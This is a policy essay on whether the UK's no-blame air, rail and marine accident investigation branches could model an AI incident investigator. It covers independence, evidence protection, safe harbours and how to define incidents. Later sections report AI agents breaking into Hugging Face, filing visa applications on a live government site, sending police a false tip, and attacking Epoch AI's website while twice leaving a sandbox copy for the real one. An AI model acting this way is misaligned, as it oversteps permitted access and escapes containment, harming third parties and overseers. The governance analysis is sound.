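# UK no-blame accident investigation branches as models for an AI incident body

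## How the UK's air, rail and marine accident branches work

Three UK government units investigate transport accidents: the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), the Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) and the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB). In their no-blame investigations, inspectors look for the causes of an accident and publish their findings so that the industry can prevent future ones. They leave fault and punishment to the police, regulators and courts. Several researchers and policy groups want governments to investigate serious AI failures in much the same way. Whether the model would work for AI depends a good deal on its legal details, because "no blame" describes only part of it.

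### Origins and purpose

The AAIB is the oldest of the three. It grew out of the Royal Flying Corps' Accidents Investigation Branch, which dates from 1915. According to the AAIB's *About us* page, the branch exists to make flying safer. It works out how and why accidents and serious incidents (events in which an accident nearly happened) occurred, and promotes action to stop them happening again.

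The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) follows Annex 13, the part of the Chicago Convention on international civil aviation that sets the rules for investigating air accidents. Annex 13 gives a role to the state where an aircraft crashed and to the states where it was registered, operated, designed and built. Investigators must normally issue a final report within about a year. *The Civil Aviation (Investigation of Air Accidents and Incidents) Regulations 2018* make the AAIB the UK's investigating authority under the Annex.

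The other two branches were set up after disasters. In 1987 the cross-channel ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized and 193 people died. Rob Loder, a principal inspector at the marine branch (MAIB), told the marine engineers' institute IMarEST (2024) that the inquiry found that government agencies were in effect investigating themselves. The MAIB was set up in response in 1989. It works under the Merchant Shipping Act 1995 and, since 15 May 2026, *The Merchant Shipping (Accident Reporting and Investigation) Regulations 2026*.

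The Ladbroke Grove crash of October 1999, in which two passenger trains collided head-on and 31 people died, led to the creation of the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB). Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended an independent rail investigator equivalent to those for air and sea, according to the RAIB's *Rail Accident Investigation Branch celebrates tenth anniversary* (2015). Parliament created the RAIB through the *Railways and Transport Safety Act 2003* to improve railway safety and prevent accidents, and it began work in October 2005.

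The limit on blame differs slightly between sectors. The sole objective of air investigations is prevention, "without the apportionment of blame or liability". Rail inspectors must not consider or determine blame, but they may report a cause even where readers are likely to infer blame from it. The marine rule is looser, since apportioning blame is not a purpose of an investigation "except so far as is necessary to achieve its objective". In practice these rules probably differ little. Explaining why a train passed a red signal means describing what the driver did and how the signal was sited. An honest account of causes will often suggest that someone was at fault, but the inspectors do not decide whether they were.

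### From notification to recommendation

An investigation starts with a legally required report. In aviation, any person involved who knows of an accident or serious incident must tell the Chief Inspector without delay, and must also tell the police if it was an accident. For marine accidents, the duty to report falls on the master, the owner, and harbour and waterway authorities. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 564 (M+F) Amendment 2 Marine Casualty and Marine Incident Reporting* states that they may not wait for the company to finish its own inquiry before reporting. Under *The Railways (Accident Investigation and Reporting) Regulations 2005*, rail companies must report the most serious types of event immediately, others within three working days, and the rest in a monthly list.

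After a branch is notified, its inspectors gather enough information to see roughly what happened. The Chief Inspector then decides whether the potential safety benefit warrants a full investigation and a published report, as the Chief Coroner's guidance to coroners, *Investigations involving the AIBs*, explains.

The law requires the branches to investigate the worst events. The RAIB must investigate serious accidents, which are broadly derailments and collisions that kill people or do major damage. The MAIB has a similar duty when, for example, someone dies on a larger UK ship trading internationally. The branches can choose whether to investigate events below those thresholds, including ones in which nobody was harmed. The RAIB's caseload in autumn 2026 included a near miss between a passenger train and a telehandler at a crossing in North Yorkshire.

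The MAIB has recently gained more discretion over which accidents to investigate. In *Reform of Statutory Instrument 2012 No. 1743*, its 2025 consultation on the new marine rules, it argued that some accidents are catastrophic for the people involved but offer little new to learn. It wanted to move inspectors from those cases to ones where they could learn more.

Once an investigation opens, the inspectors have strong powers. The *Air Accidents Investigation Branch Briefing Note* (2018) lists among these free access to the site and wreckage, and immediate access to the flight recorders. AAIB inspectors can summon a witness to answer questions or produce documents. They can also enter and search premises and take things away, but entering a home requires the occupier's consent or a warrant unless the need is urgent.

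A person who refuses to answer an RAIB inspector without reasonable excuse, or who knowingly misleads one, risks up to 51 weeks in prison. If a question arises over whether a step another body proposes in its own inquiry is wise, the 2003 Act lets the RAIB's Chief Inspector settle it.

The marine rules deal at length with preserving evidence. After a reportable accident, the master and owner must keep charts, logs and recordings unaltered, and must stop the voyage data recorder (a ship's equivalent of the black box) from overwriting its data. The duty lapses after 30 days if the MAIB has not announced an investigation. If the Chief Inspector has reason to fear that a ship will leave with its crew and evidence aboard, the MAIB can require the owner to keep the ship accessible.

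Inspectors then work out the causes, including indirect contributing factors. A marine report, for instance, covers mechanical, human and organisational factors. If inspectors find a danger that cannot wait for the final report, they issue advice at once. The RAIB's *Two decades of improving railway safety* (2025) reports that the rail branch issued 52 urgent safety advice notices in its first twenty years. The branches also publish interim reports, as the RAIB did after two passenger trains collided near Elstow in Bedfordshire on 19 June 2026.

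People whose reputations could suffer from a report can comment before it is published. The AAIB must send them the relevant parts of its analysis and allow 28 days for written comments. The MAIB sends them a draft and allows 30 days. In both cases, the investigators decide what to change, and recipients who disclose the material without permission break the law. Each branch can reopen a case after publication if significant new evidence emerges.

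The inspectors can also make safety recommendations, which are published proposals to a regulator, company or other body. The branches cannot enforce them. Until this year, the 2012 marine rules required a shipping company to reply to a recommendation but set no penalty for ignoring it. Under the 2026 marine regulations, the Chief Inspector can require the recipient to consider the recommendation and answer within 30 days, either with a plan and a timetable or with an explanation of why it will not act. Failing to answer without a reasonable excuse is now an offence punishable by a fine, but a recipient can still lawfully refuse to act if it gives reasons. The MAIB publishes information on the responses each year, so refusals are generally public.

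### Independence inside a government department

All three branches belong to the Department for Transport, and the minister who runs it, the Secretary of State, appoints their inspectors. They are independent mainly because they are separate from the safety regulators and report directly to the minister. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) describes itself as a "stand-alone" branch, completely separate from the Civil Aviation Authority, with a Chief Inspector who answers directly to the Secretary of State.

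Wordsworth, writing in the trade magazine RailStaff, reports that the chief inspector of the rail branch, the RAIB, also reports directly to the Secretary of State on investigation matters. Periam, in Fishing News, describes the same reporting line for the marine branch, the MAIB, and says it is fully independent of the marine regulator, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency. The RAIB also has a legal duty to conduct every investigation without undermining its independence.

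The Cullen inquiry heard the fullest arguments for separating investigators from regulators. Before Ladbroke Grove, Her Majesty's Railway Inspectorate both oversaw safety standards and investigated accidents. *A Highways Accident Investigation Branch*, by the transport lawyers Jackson and Kyle (2018), recounts the debate. Counsel for the Inspectorate said that there was no evidence of a conflict of interest and that each job informed the other. The rest of the industry criticised the arrangement, and Cullen agreed with the critics because an investigation might have to examine the regulator's own decisions. Today the Office of Rail and Road enforces safety standards, the Rail Safety and Standards Board sets them, Network Rail manages the track and the RAIB investigates accidents.

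The same reasoning applies to a transport department, whose decisions can also contribute to an accident. The Herald of Free Enterprise inquiry recognised this and, according to the maritime charity Trinity House, called for a body "wholly separate from the Department". The government instead set up the MAIB as a branch of the Department. The MAIB's *25 years making the seas safer* (2014) describes the branch as "operationally independent". That independence covers the conduct of investigations, but the minister remains in charge of appointments.

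Poland had a similar structure, and Jackson and Kyle report that an Advocate General, who advises the EU's highest court, concluded that the country had failed to guarantee its rail investigators' independence from a transport minister who also controlled the track manager and a train company. The British branches still have a good reputation for independence, which rests more on their legal mandates and ministers' restraint than on their position within government.

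### Police, coroners and the courts

After a fatal accident, several inquiries usually run at the same time. The police look for crimes, the regulator looks for breaches of its rules, and a coroner, an independent judicial officer, establishes how the victims died. Annex 13 recommends that proceedings to apportion blame stay separate from the safety investigation. In Britain, a 2008 memorandum between the three branches and the Crown Prosecution Service puts this into practice, according to SKYbrary's *Accident Investigation, Safety Data Disclosure & Related Legal Procedure* (2022). The AAIB asks the emergency services to avoid the phrase "joint investigation" when talking to the press. The branches need not wait for legal proceedings to end. The RAIB, for example, can investigate and report while a prosecution is under way, subject to contempt of court law.

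Some evidence is unique, and whoever reaches the wreck first will have it. The marine rules now specify what the MAIB may give to police, coroners and other authorities that had their own legal right to collect it. The list covers physical objects, photographs from the scene, and recordings other than those from the voyage data recorder, but not witness statements.

Statements, like medical information and cockpit recordings, are protected evidence. The branches may not release this material for other purposes unless a court orders it. For air accidents, the court must find that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the adverse domestic and international impact on that investigation or any future one. For marine accidents, the court must weigh the public interest in the administration of justice against harm to present and future investigations and to relations with other countries, and must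 take the Chief Inspector's views into account.

The leading decision followed the 2015 Shoreham air show crash, in which a display aircraft hit a main road and killed eleven people. Sussex Police asked the High Court for the witness statements that the AAIB had taken. In 2016 the court refused, finding it "almost inconceivable" that such statements could ever properly be released. It reasoned that disclosure would have a "serious and chilling effect" on witnesses in later accidents, who would stop speaking as candidly as investigators need. The court did give the police film shot from inside the cockpit, so courts can allow disclosure when it would not make people less willing to talk to investigators.

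The same year, the High Court held that a coroner could not compel the AAIB to release a cockpit recording, which the Norfolk coroner had demanded after a fatal helicopter crash. The judges also said how inquests should treat the branches' work, in passages that the Chief Coroner now sets out for all coroners. A coroner should not reinvestigate the accident, and should treat the branch's findings as the evidence on what caused it, unless there is credible evidence that the branch's investigation was "incomplete, flawed or deficient". In 2022 the court endorsed this approach and called the exception a strict requirement, which an expert's disagreement with the AAIB is not enough to meet.

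These rulings protect the raw evidence and give the finished report considerable authority, which can hurt the people it describes. In Rogers v Hoyle (2014), the family of a passenger who had died in a light aircraft sued the pilot and relied on the AAIB's report. The pilot asked the courts to exclude the report, but the Court of Appeal admitted it and left the trial judge to decide how much weight to give it. A claimant can therefore use an AAIB report to help prove negligence, even though the AAIB may not apportion blame.

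Unlike the 2018 air regulations, the 2026 marine regulations make the MAIB's reports inadmissible in proceedings about liability unless a court orders otherwise. The MAIB had found that third parties were pressing witnesses to hand over their statements for use in blame-focused proceedings. Witnesses now get a transcript only so that they can comment on the draft report.

The "no blame" principle restricts the investigator but gives nobody immunity. The police can interview the same pilot as the investigator, gather their own evidence and bring charges. They did so after the Shoreham crash, and a jury acquitted the pilot of manslaughter in 2019. Airline crews have seldom been prosecuted. SKYbrary listed no criminal prosecutions arising from major fatal accidents to multi-crew public transport aircraft in the UK between 1989 and 2022. That record partly reflects prosecutors' choices, and no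 rule guarantees that it will continue.

The limited protection that witnesses have comes from legislation. Jackson and Kyle warn that a "shadow" investigator, operating without a statute, could neither compel people to speak nor keep what they said from the police.

### What the branches produce

In 2025 the AAIB (2026) published 198 final reports, of which 133 were on record-only investigations, 49 on investigations by correspondence and 16 on full field investigations. The investigations led to 9 safety recommendations and 97 significant safety actions that the industry took voluntarily. Companies seem to make most changes during an investigation, before they receive a formal recommendation, so counting only recommendations would miss most of the AAIB's apparent influence.

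None of these figures shows that flying became safer. The AAIB itself attributes the 97 actions to its investigations, but nobody can know how many the companies would have taken anyway, and some may not have worked. A low number of recommendations could reflect a year with few safety problems, companies that acted quickly, or inspectors who were reluctant to make them.

The rail figures have the same weakness. The RAIB made 1,891 recommendations in twenty years, and the railway became statistically safer over that time, but Andrew Hall, then the RAIB's chief inspector, also credited new technology, organisational change and a better understanding of risk. Individual cases are more persuasive because a change can be traced to a finding. After the tanker Braer ran aground in Shetland in 1993 and spilled nearly 85,000 tonnes of crude oil, the MAIB's investigation led the coastguard to station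 emergency towing vessels around the coast.

The British branches also do something that many of their counterparts abroad do not, which is publish. Mark Searle, global director of safety at the airline trade body IATA, told Reuters in November 2026 that final reports appear for only about half of the accidents investigated under international rules, in a story that ran as Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026). Searle saw no sign of improvement. China has yet to publish a final report on the loss of a China Eastern flight in 2022. India's report on the Air India crash that killed 260 people in June 2025 had no clear publication date either. (The Indian investigator, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, shares the initials AAIB and has no connection with the British branch.)

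Hassan Shahidi, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, said agencies usually blame a shortage of expert staff, and that some cases are sensitive because investigators suspect someone brought the aircraft down on purpose. Annex 13 has bound these countries for decades, but it has not been enough to get the reports published.

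## Keeping an AI investigator independent of regulators and prosecutors

Some people who want to copy the transport branches for AI are asking for incident reporting, meaning a duty, or at least a channel, to tell an authority that something has gone wrong. Others want an investigator who would find out why. Many proposals include both, and press coverage tends not to distinguish them, but a government could collect incident reports for years without investigating any of them.

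### Who has proposed what

In *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (2021), Carl Macrae, a professor at Nottingham University Business School, proposes that AI investigators copy the way accident investigators think. "Tin kickers" is a nickname for air crash investigators, who pick through wreckage. Accident investigators look at the whole system around a failure, from the technology up to the regulator. They ask why people's actions made sense in the circumstances rather than whether anyone broke a rule, and they do not attribute blame. They involve everyone with a stake in the accident but decide the findings themselves. The Blade Runners of the film secretly hunt down and destroy rogue machines, and Macrae sees something of that attitude when people blame a human operator for the failure of a complex AI system. The paper is only a few pages long and does not discuss who would employ AI investigators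 or what legal powers they would need.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes requiring companies by law to report certain incidents and letting anyone else report voluntarily. An independent agency would investigate the significant cases, find the root causes and recommend safety rules. Its American models are the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which does regulate. Perhaps because of that mixture, Dixon and Frase also expect the agency to "keep AI actors accountable", which is not the job of any British branch. In a 2025 follow-up, CSET repeated the call for an investigator, who could uncover information that is not apparent when an incident is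 first reported.

The most recent proposal is *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Two months earlier, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kara points out that Californian officials thought the break-in fell below their state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. Kara wants governments to require one for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would also have to plan how to fix the failures, and someone would check that they had done so. This part of the plan goes beyond the transport model, because the British branches can't enforce their recommendations. The brief addresses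 US states and the EU, not the UK.

In June 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a UK think tank, made a proposal that was mainly about reporting AI incidents. Digital Watch's *CLTR urges UK government to create formal system for managing AI misuse* compared the proposed system to the AAIB. In *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane set out the think tank's case that news outlets had recorded over 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014 and ministers had no central picture of them. The executive summary cites aviation and medicine as industries in which authorities collect and investigate incidents, but it neither mentions the AAIB nor asks for a separate investigator. Shaffer Shane wanted the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, then responsible for AI policy, to build its own capacity to "monitor, investigate and respond to incidents", perhaps starting with a pilot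 database.

Placing the investigators inside a policy department would put them among the officials who write AI policy. Shaffer Shane also wanted the government to report failures in its own use of AI, such as wrongly withdrawn benefits, and a unit in that position would struggle to investigate those failures credibly.

Fox-Sowell's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes an Aspen Institute framework that would give American states set procedures to follow when AI produces dangerous results.

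### Where a UK investigator could sit

Any British AI incident body would have very little existing law to build on. *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The ten gaps it lists include the absence of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The lack of an accident investigator is not among them, although the MPs want independent verification of companies' safety claims.

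Ministers have not committed themselves. In September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote to the committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, offered MPs four principles, which he called the start of a conversation. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Under the principles, developers would report incidents rapidly, and independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, would check how well developers manage risks. Such checks are closer to auditing than to accident investigation.

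The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests AI models, is the obvious home for an investigator. It already employs people who understand the models, and such people are scarce. It also works with AI companies and has no power to punish them. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) made much the same argument in the United States for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a non-regulatory agency with nearly 300 leading companies in its AI safety consortium. However, ARI was proposing a reporting hub, and receiving reports is less delicate than deciding what caused a failure.

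AISI may have been involved in the events under investigation. Suppose it tests a model before release and finds nothing alarming, and agents running on that model later break into a hospital's network. An investigator would have to ask whether the tests could have found the weakness, how much time and access the testers had, and what they told ministers, so AISI's own staff would be witnesses. Lord Cullen wanted rail investigators kept apart from the rail regulator for a similar reason. Although AISI is not a regulator, having examined the model beforehand would give it a conflict of interest.

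AISI also depends on the companies' goodwill. The committee says voluntary cooperation has made the institute's work possible, but warns that it does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents or give access to new models before release. A team that needs a developer's permission to test a new model has a reason to be lenient about that developer's earlier ones. AISI's staff might well resist that pressure, but outsiders would have no good way to tell whether they had.

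A new regulator could investigate instead, and could then enforce its findings. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes letting a government agency examine the inside of an AI system, work out the root cause of an incident and order every relevant provider to improve its security. The proposal covers only the most extreme threats to national security, where waiting for companies to act voluntarily would be hard to defend. Without such a power, companies can ignore an investigator's recommendations. Macrae gives the example of Tesla, which did not even acknowledge federal investigators' recommendations after a fatal 2016 crash involving its automated driving system.

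People are likely to be less candid with an investigator who can fine their employer. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim drew on nine industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). According to a summary on the website Paper Notes, they found that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two aims tend to need opposite rules. For example, punishment discourages voluntary reports. They suggest that governments may need separate systems. If that holds for investigations as well as reports, the agency that Dixon and Frase describe would have trouble doing both its jobs.

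The Commons committee's reasoning also points towards a regulator separate from AISI. The MPs want to protect the institute's voluntary relationships and access to talent, but they also want statutory powers, which would be hard to combine with those aims in one body. An investigator independent of both would give AI roughly the division of labour that the railways have had since 2005. AISI would test models, a regulator would enforce rules, and a third body would investigate failures, including any to which the other two had contributed. The investigator could still borrow AISI specialists who had not helped test the model under investigation, and treat the institute's test results like any other evidence. This is probably the most workable arrangement for an investigator in a small field.

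When the AAIB finds a weakness in the rules for aircraft, it can write to the Civil Aviation Authority, which can change them. The UK has no equivalent regulator for frontier AI. An AI investigator could send its recommendations to ministers, developers or existing regulators. ITPro's *Reports* notes that one of these regulators, the Information Commissioner's Office, is looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after the recent security incidents, but its remit is data protection rather than AI safety in general. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes many regulators tackling some AI harms with no single body to co-ordinate them.

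Government policy explains part of the gap. Narayan told Parliament in April 2026, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that regulators should deal with most AI "at the point of use". A health regulator can act on a recommendation about how hospitals use a chatbot, but it can do very little about how a company in San Francisco contains its agents during testing. Most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, which the business committee describes as beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach.

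The new marine rules let the Chief Inspector require a reply to a recommendation, with reasons for any refusal. Parliament could impose a similar duty on AI companies that do business in the UK. The duty would be useful even without a regulator, because a company's published refusal would give customers, MPs and foreign regulators information they could act on. An investigator could therefore start work before a regulator exists, though it would rely on publicity for most of its influence.

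An AI investigator would also need to be independent of the industry. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, complained that the chair of ARIA, a public research funder, intended to stay in post after taking a senior role at Anthropic. Her letter for the committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), calls this "a clear conflict of interest". An AI investigator would recruit from the same small group of experts, many of whom have worked for a frontier developer or might want to. Separating the investigator from the regulator would not prevent these conflicts, so it would need rules on shareholdings, past employment and future jobs.

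### Lessons from hospitals and self-driving cars

The UK has already tried to extend the branch model beyond air, rail and sea. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) began investigating failures in English healthcare in 2017. It had no Act of its own, so it could not compel evidence or promise witnesses confidentiality. The Health and Care Act 2022 replaced it with the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which opened in October 2023 with powers to demand information and a legal "safe space" for what it collects. HSSIB may disclose protected material only in limited circumstances, such as to address a serious and continuing risk to patients or when the High Court orders it under a test much like the one for air accidents.

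In July 2025, less than two years later, Penny Dash's government-commissioned review of patient safety bodies recommended transferring HSSIB's functions to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and care providers in England. The review's main criticism was that too many organisations were working on patient safety. That concern is reasonable, and anyone proposing another AI body will face it too. But the Care Quality Commission can prosecute hospitals, and a nurse who would talk freely to HSSIB might hesitate to talk to an investigator who works for the same organisation as the inspectors. Legislation could preserve the safe space inside the regulator, but staff would have to trust the separation between two parts of one organisation, which is harder to explain to a frightened witness than a separate organisation is.

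HSSIB was still working under its own name in September 2026. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (Taylor, 2026) quotes HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, on a new investigation into ambient voice technology, software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. England therefore already has a no-blame investigator looking into a use of AI. Its remit is healthcare, so it would not normally investigate a frontier developer's failures outside that field.

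The other attempt concerns roads. ETSC's *UK government may launch a road collision investigation authority* (2021) describes a consultation on a road branch that would have worked much like the AAIB and covered self-driving vehicles. It would have studied patterns across many collisions as well as individual crashes, which was sensible given the number of collisions. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is narrower. It provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised self-driving vehicles to reduce risk, without establishing blame or liability.

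These inspectors are the closest thing in British law to an AI accident investigator, but they have no track record. The government plans to have the Act's full regime in place in the second half of 2027. The arrangement also repeats an old weakness, because the Secretary of State both appoints the inspectors and is responsible for authorising the vehicles. If an authorised car kills someone, the inspectors may have to say that their own department should not have approved it. The Herald of Free Enterprise inquiry raised a similar concern in 1987.

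### Candour when lawyers are watching

A no-blame investigation works only if people talk to investigators, and AI developers currently have strong reasons not to. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had already subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios then reported that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

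An accident investigator would want to know what OpenAI understood about the weaknesses in its containment and what it did about them, and California's lawyers want to know nearly the same things. Any competent lawyer would therefore tell the engineers involved to say as little as possible to anyone, and British investigators could do little to reassure them. Parliament can stop British courts from ordering the disclosure of witness statements, or at least make such orders difficult to obtain, but it can't bind a court in California. AI has no treaty equivalent to aviation's Annex 13, under which many countries accept similar limits on the use of investigators' evidence.

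Some companies disclose incidents even under threat of legal action. In October 2026, while the FTC was investigating it, Anthropic revealed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website after a practice form failed to load. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. But a company that discloses voluntarily chooses which incidents to report and how much to say about them. Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published about its safety work. Companies can have legitimate security reasons for redactions, but an investigator needs answers to questions the company would prefer not to be asked.

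Kara proposes piloting safe harbour arrangements, which limit the legal penalties for a company that reports an incident promptly and candidly. Before the recent incidents, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, had proposed shielding companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, along with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. A safe harbour goes further than the British branches' rules, which protect what a witness says, because it could also reduce what a company has to pay.

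Critics object that this would protect negligent firms. A developer could neglect containment, report the resulting incident within the hour and escape most of the consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) supports liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor", because that liability gives force to a developer's other obligations. People harmed by AI also have an interest in liability. The human rights committee found that some already struggle to get redress, partly because large developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems.

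Supporters can reply that prosecutors can still build their own case, as British police do after air crashes. A similar safe harbour would keep a company's report out of court but still allow the company to be prosecuted on other evidence.

The reply is weaker for AI than for aviation because there is usually no wreckage for the police to examine. Most of the evidence is on the developer's computers, and prosecutors may learn that it exists only from the protected report. If the safe harbour covered everything the report led to, they could have no evidence to use. A workable version would therefore protect the report and staff statements but leave the underlying logs, emails and test results open to any authority with the legal power to demand them. The protection would also lapse if the company had hidden something or knowingly ignored the danger. These limits would answer most of the objection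 about negligent firms, but they would also make the safe harbour less attractive to the companies with the most wrongdoing to disclose.

In a British version, Parliament could reduce British penalties for a company that came forward, but it could not stop an American state from suing over the same incident. Lawyers for the largest developers usually worry more about the American case.

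## Deciding which AI events to investigate

An AI investigator would need a legal definition of the events that companies must report, and a way to choose which of them to investigate. In aviation, people involved in a flight can usually tell whether something reportable has happened, and the AAIB's inspectors then decide how much work it deserves. With AI, it is difficult even to tell whether a reportable event has happened.

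### What counts as an accident in transport

UK law takes its definition of an air accident from *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), which Parliament kept, with amendments, after Brexit. An accident must be connected with the operation of an aircraft and happen between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has got off. It must also have at least one of three results: it kills or seriously injures someone who was in the aircraft, touched part of it or stood in its jet blast; it damages the aircraft badly enough to affect its strength or performance and normally to need major repair; or it leaves the aircraft missing or completely inaccessible. The definition excludes, for example, small dents in the aircraft's skin and injuries that people inflict on themselves or each other.

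In aviation, a serious incident is one with "a high probability of an accident" and differs from an accident "only in the result", according to the international definition quoted in the AAIB's *30 years of investigating Serious Incidents* (2025). A typical example is a near collision that forces a pilot to take avoiding action.

In July 2017 a Boeing 737 took off from Belfast with its engines at 60% of their maximum rated thrust, largely because the flight computer used an outside temperature of -52°C instead of 16°C. The aircraft hit a runway light 29 metres beyond the end of the runway and flew on to Corfu undamaged. The AAIB treated this as a serious incident because an engine failure at the wrong moment could have been catastrophic.

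The other branches also define their worst cases by physical results. A serious rail accident is a derailment or collision that kills someone, seriously injures at least five people or does extensive damage. At sea, the top category covers the loss of a ship, a death or severe environmental damage.

These tests are workable because a journey has a beginning and an end, everyone knows which vehicle was involved, and injuries and damage are usually visible. A pilot can report an accident without knowing what caused it.

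The same tests can cover software, provided it affected a particular aircraft. In July 2020 a TUI Boeing 737 left Birmingham more than 1,200 kg heavier than its load sheet stated. The booking system had counted 38 women with the title "Miss" as children and gave each a standard weight of 35 kg instead of 69 kg. The AAIB investigated, although it found that the error had not compromised the flight's safety.

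A different body investigated a much larger failure. On 28 August 2023 NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, became unable to process flight plans automatically. One plan contained two waypoints with the same name, which the software could not handle, and both the main system and its backup shut down. Controllers processed plans by hand and restricted traffic, which kept aircraft safely apart but disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers.

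The Civil Aviation Authority commissioned an independent panel to review the failure. The legal definitions probably explain why the AAIB did not review it, since the failure damaged no aircraft and brought none close to an accident. Most of the harm was delay and expense. A separate panel could also look at how airlines treated stranded passengers, which is outside an accident investigator's usual work. Many AI failures would be more like this one than like the overweight 737.

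The AAIB has some discretion to investigate events that are not formally accidents or serious incidents. In July 2013 a fire broke out in a parked, empty Boeing 787 at Heathrow. Nobody had boarded to fly, so the fire fell into neither category, but the Chief Inspector used this discretion to investigate it as a serious incident. Inspectors traced the fire to the battery of an emergency transmitter, whose wires had probably been trapped under a cover, and made fourteen safety recommendations. An AI body would need a similar power to investigate models that go wrong before release.

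### Why AI events are harder to define

An update to a chatbot could make its advice on drug doses slightly worse, leading a few hundred of its millions of users to take too much of a drug. Each user would see one bad answer, and doctors would see scattered cases with no obvious connection. The harm could exceed that of a plane crash without anyone witnessing an accident. An investigator could treat the release of the update as the event, but only after somebody had noticed the pattern.

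AI events may also have no clear beginning or end. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the local news site Mission Local noted that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, well before the period that outside investigators examined. Reuters then linked the company's agents to the hijacking of a German website, also in May. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, relayed the Wikimedia Foundation's finding that OpenAI agents had edited its wikis. These could be several incidents or parts of one, and an investigator might not know which until well into the investigation.

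Companies can also fail to notice an event. The Belfast aircraft left a broken light as evidence. Hoefer reports a less visible case, in which an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip in July 2026 and the company did not detect it until late September.

Misuse is also hard to rule out when an event is first reported. Aviation's definition excludes injuries that people inflict on each other, and voluntary US federal guidance from October 2026 attempts a similar distinction for AI. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, and it excludes events caused primarily by an attacker's hidden instructions. This distinction is sensible in a final report but awkward at the start, because a company may need days to find out whether anyone was directing the agent. A reporting rule would work better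 if it depended on something the company can see straight away, such as an agent entering a system it had no permission to use.

Testing raises the hardest problem. There is still no agreed definition of an AI incident, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that no consensus had emerged by July 2025. Its working definition covers events that caused real-world harm and events that could have done so, but almost any misbehaviour by a capable agent could have caused harm. Inspectors at Belfast knew the runway's length and the engines' thrust, so they could say fairly precisely how close the aircraft had come to disaster. Nobody can yet say how close an agent that breaks into one company's servers has come to causing something worse, because the steps from the small event to a larger one are poorly understood.

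The federal guidance partly avoids this problem. A control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer, so the company can report a breached limit without estimating what might have followed. But the guidance also defines a control near-miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and identifying one still requires some guesswork.

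### Three events under four sets of rules

Three events from 2026 show how much depends on the wording. In the first, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. In the second, an Anthropic model filed incomplete visa applications on the live State Department site. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and nineteen to August, and reports that the department had processed none of them when they came to light.

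The third event involved Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) reports that in October the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch's live website for answers that did not exist, tried to attack its database and impersonated its staff. When the testers redirected them to a local copy of the site, the agents worked out that it was a copy and twice went back to the real one. The agents accessed no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026).

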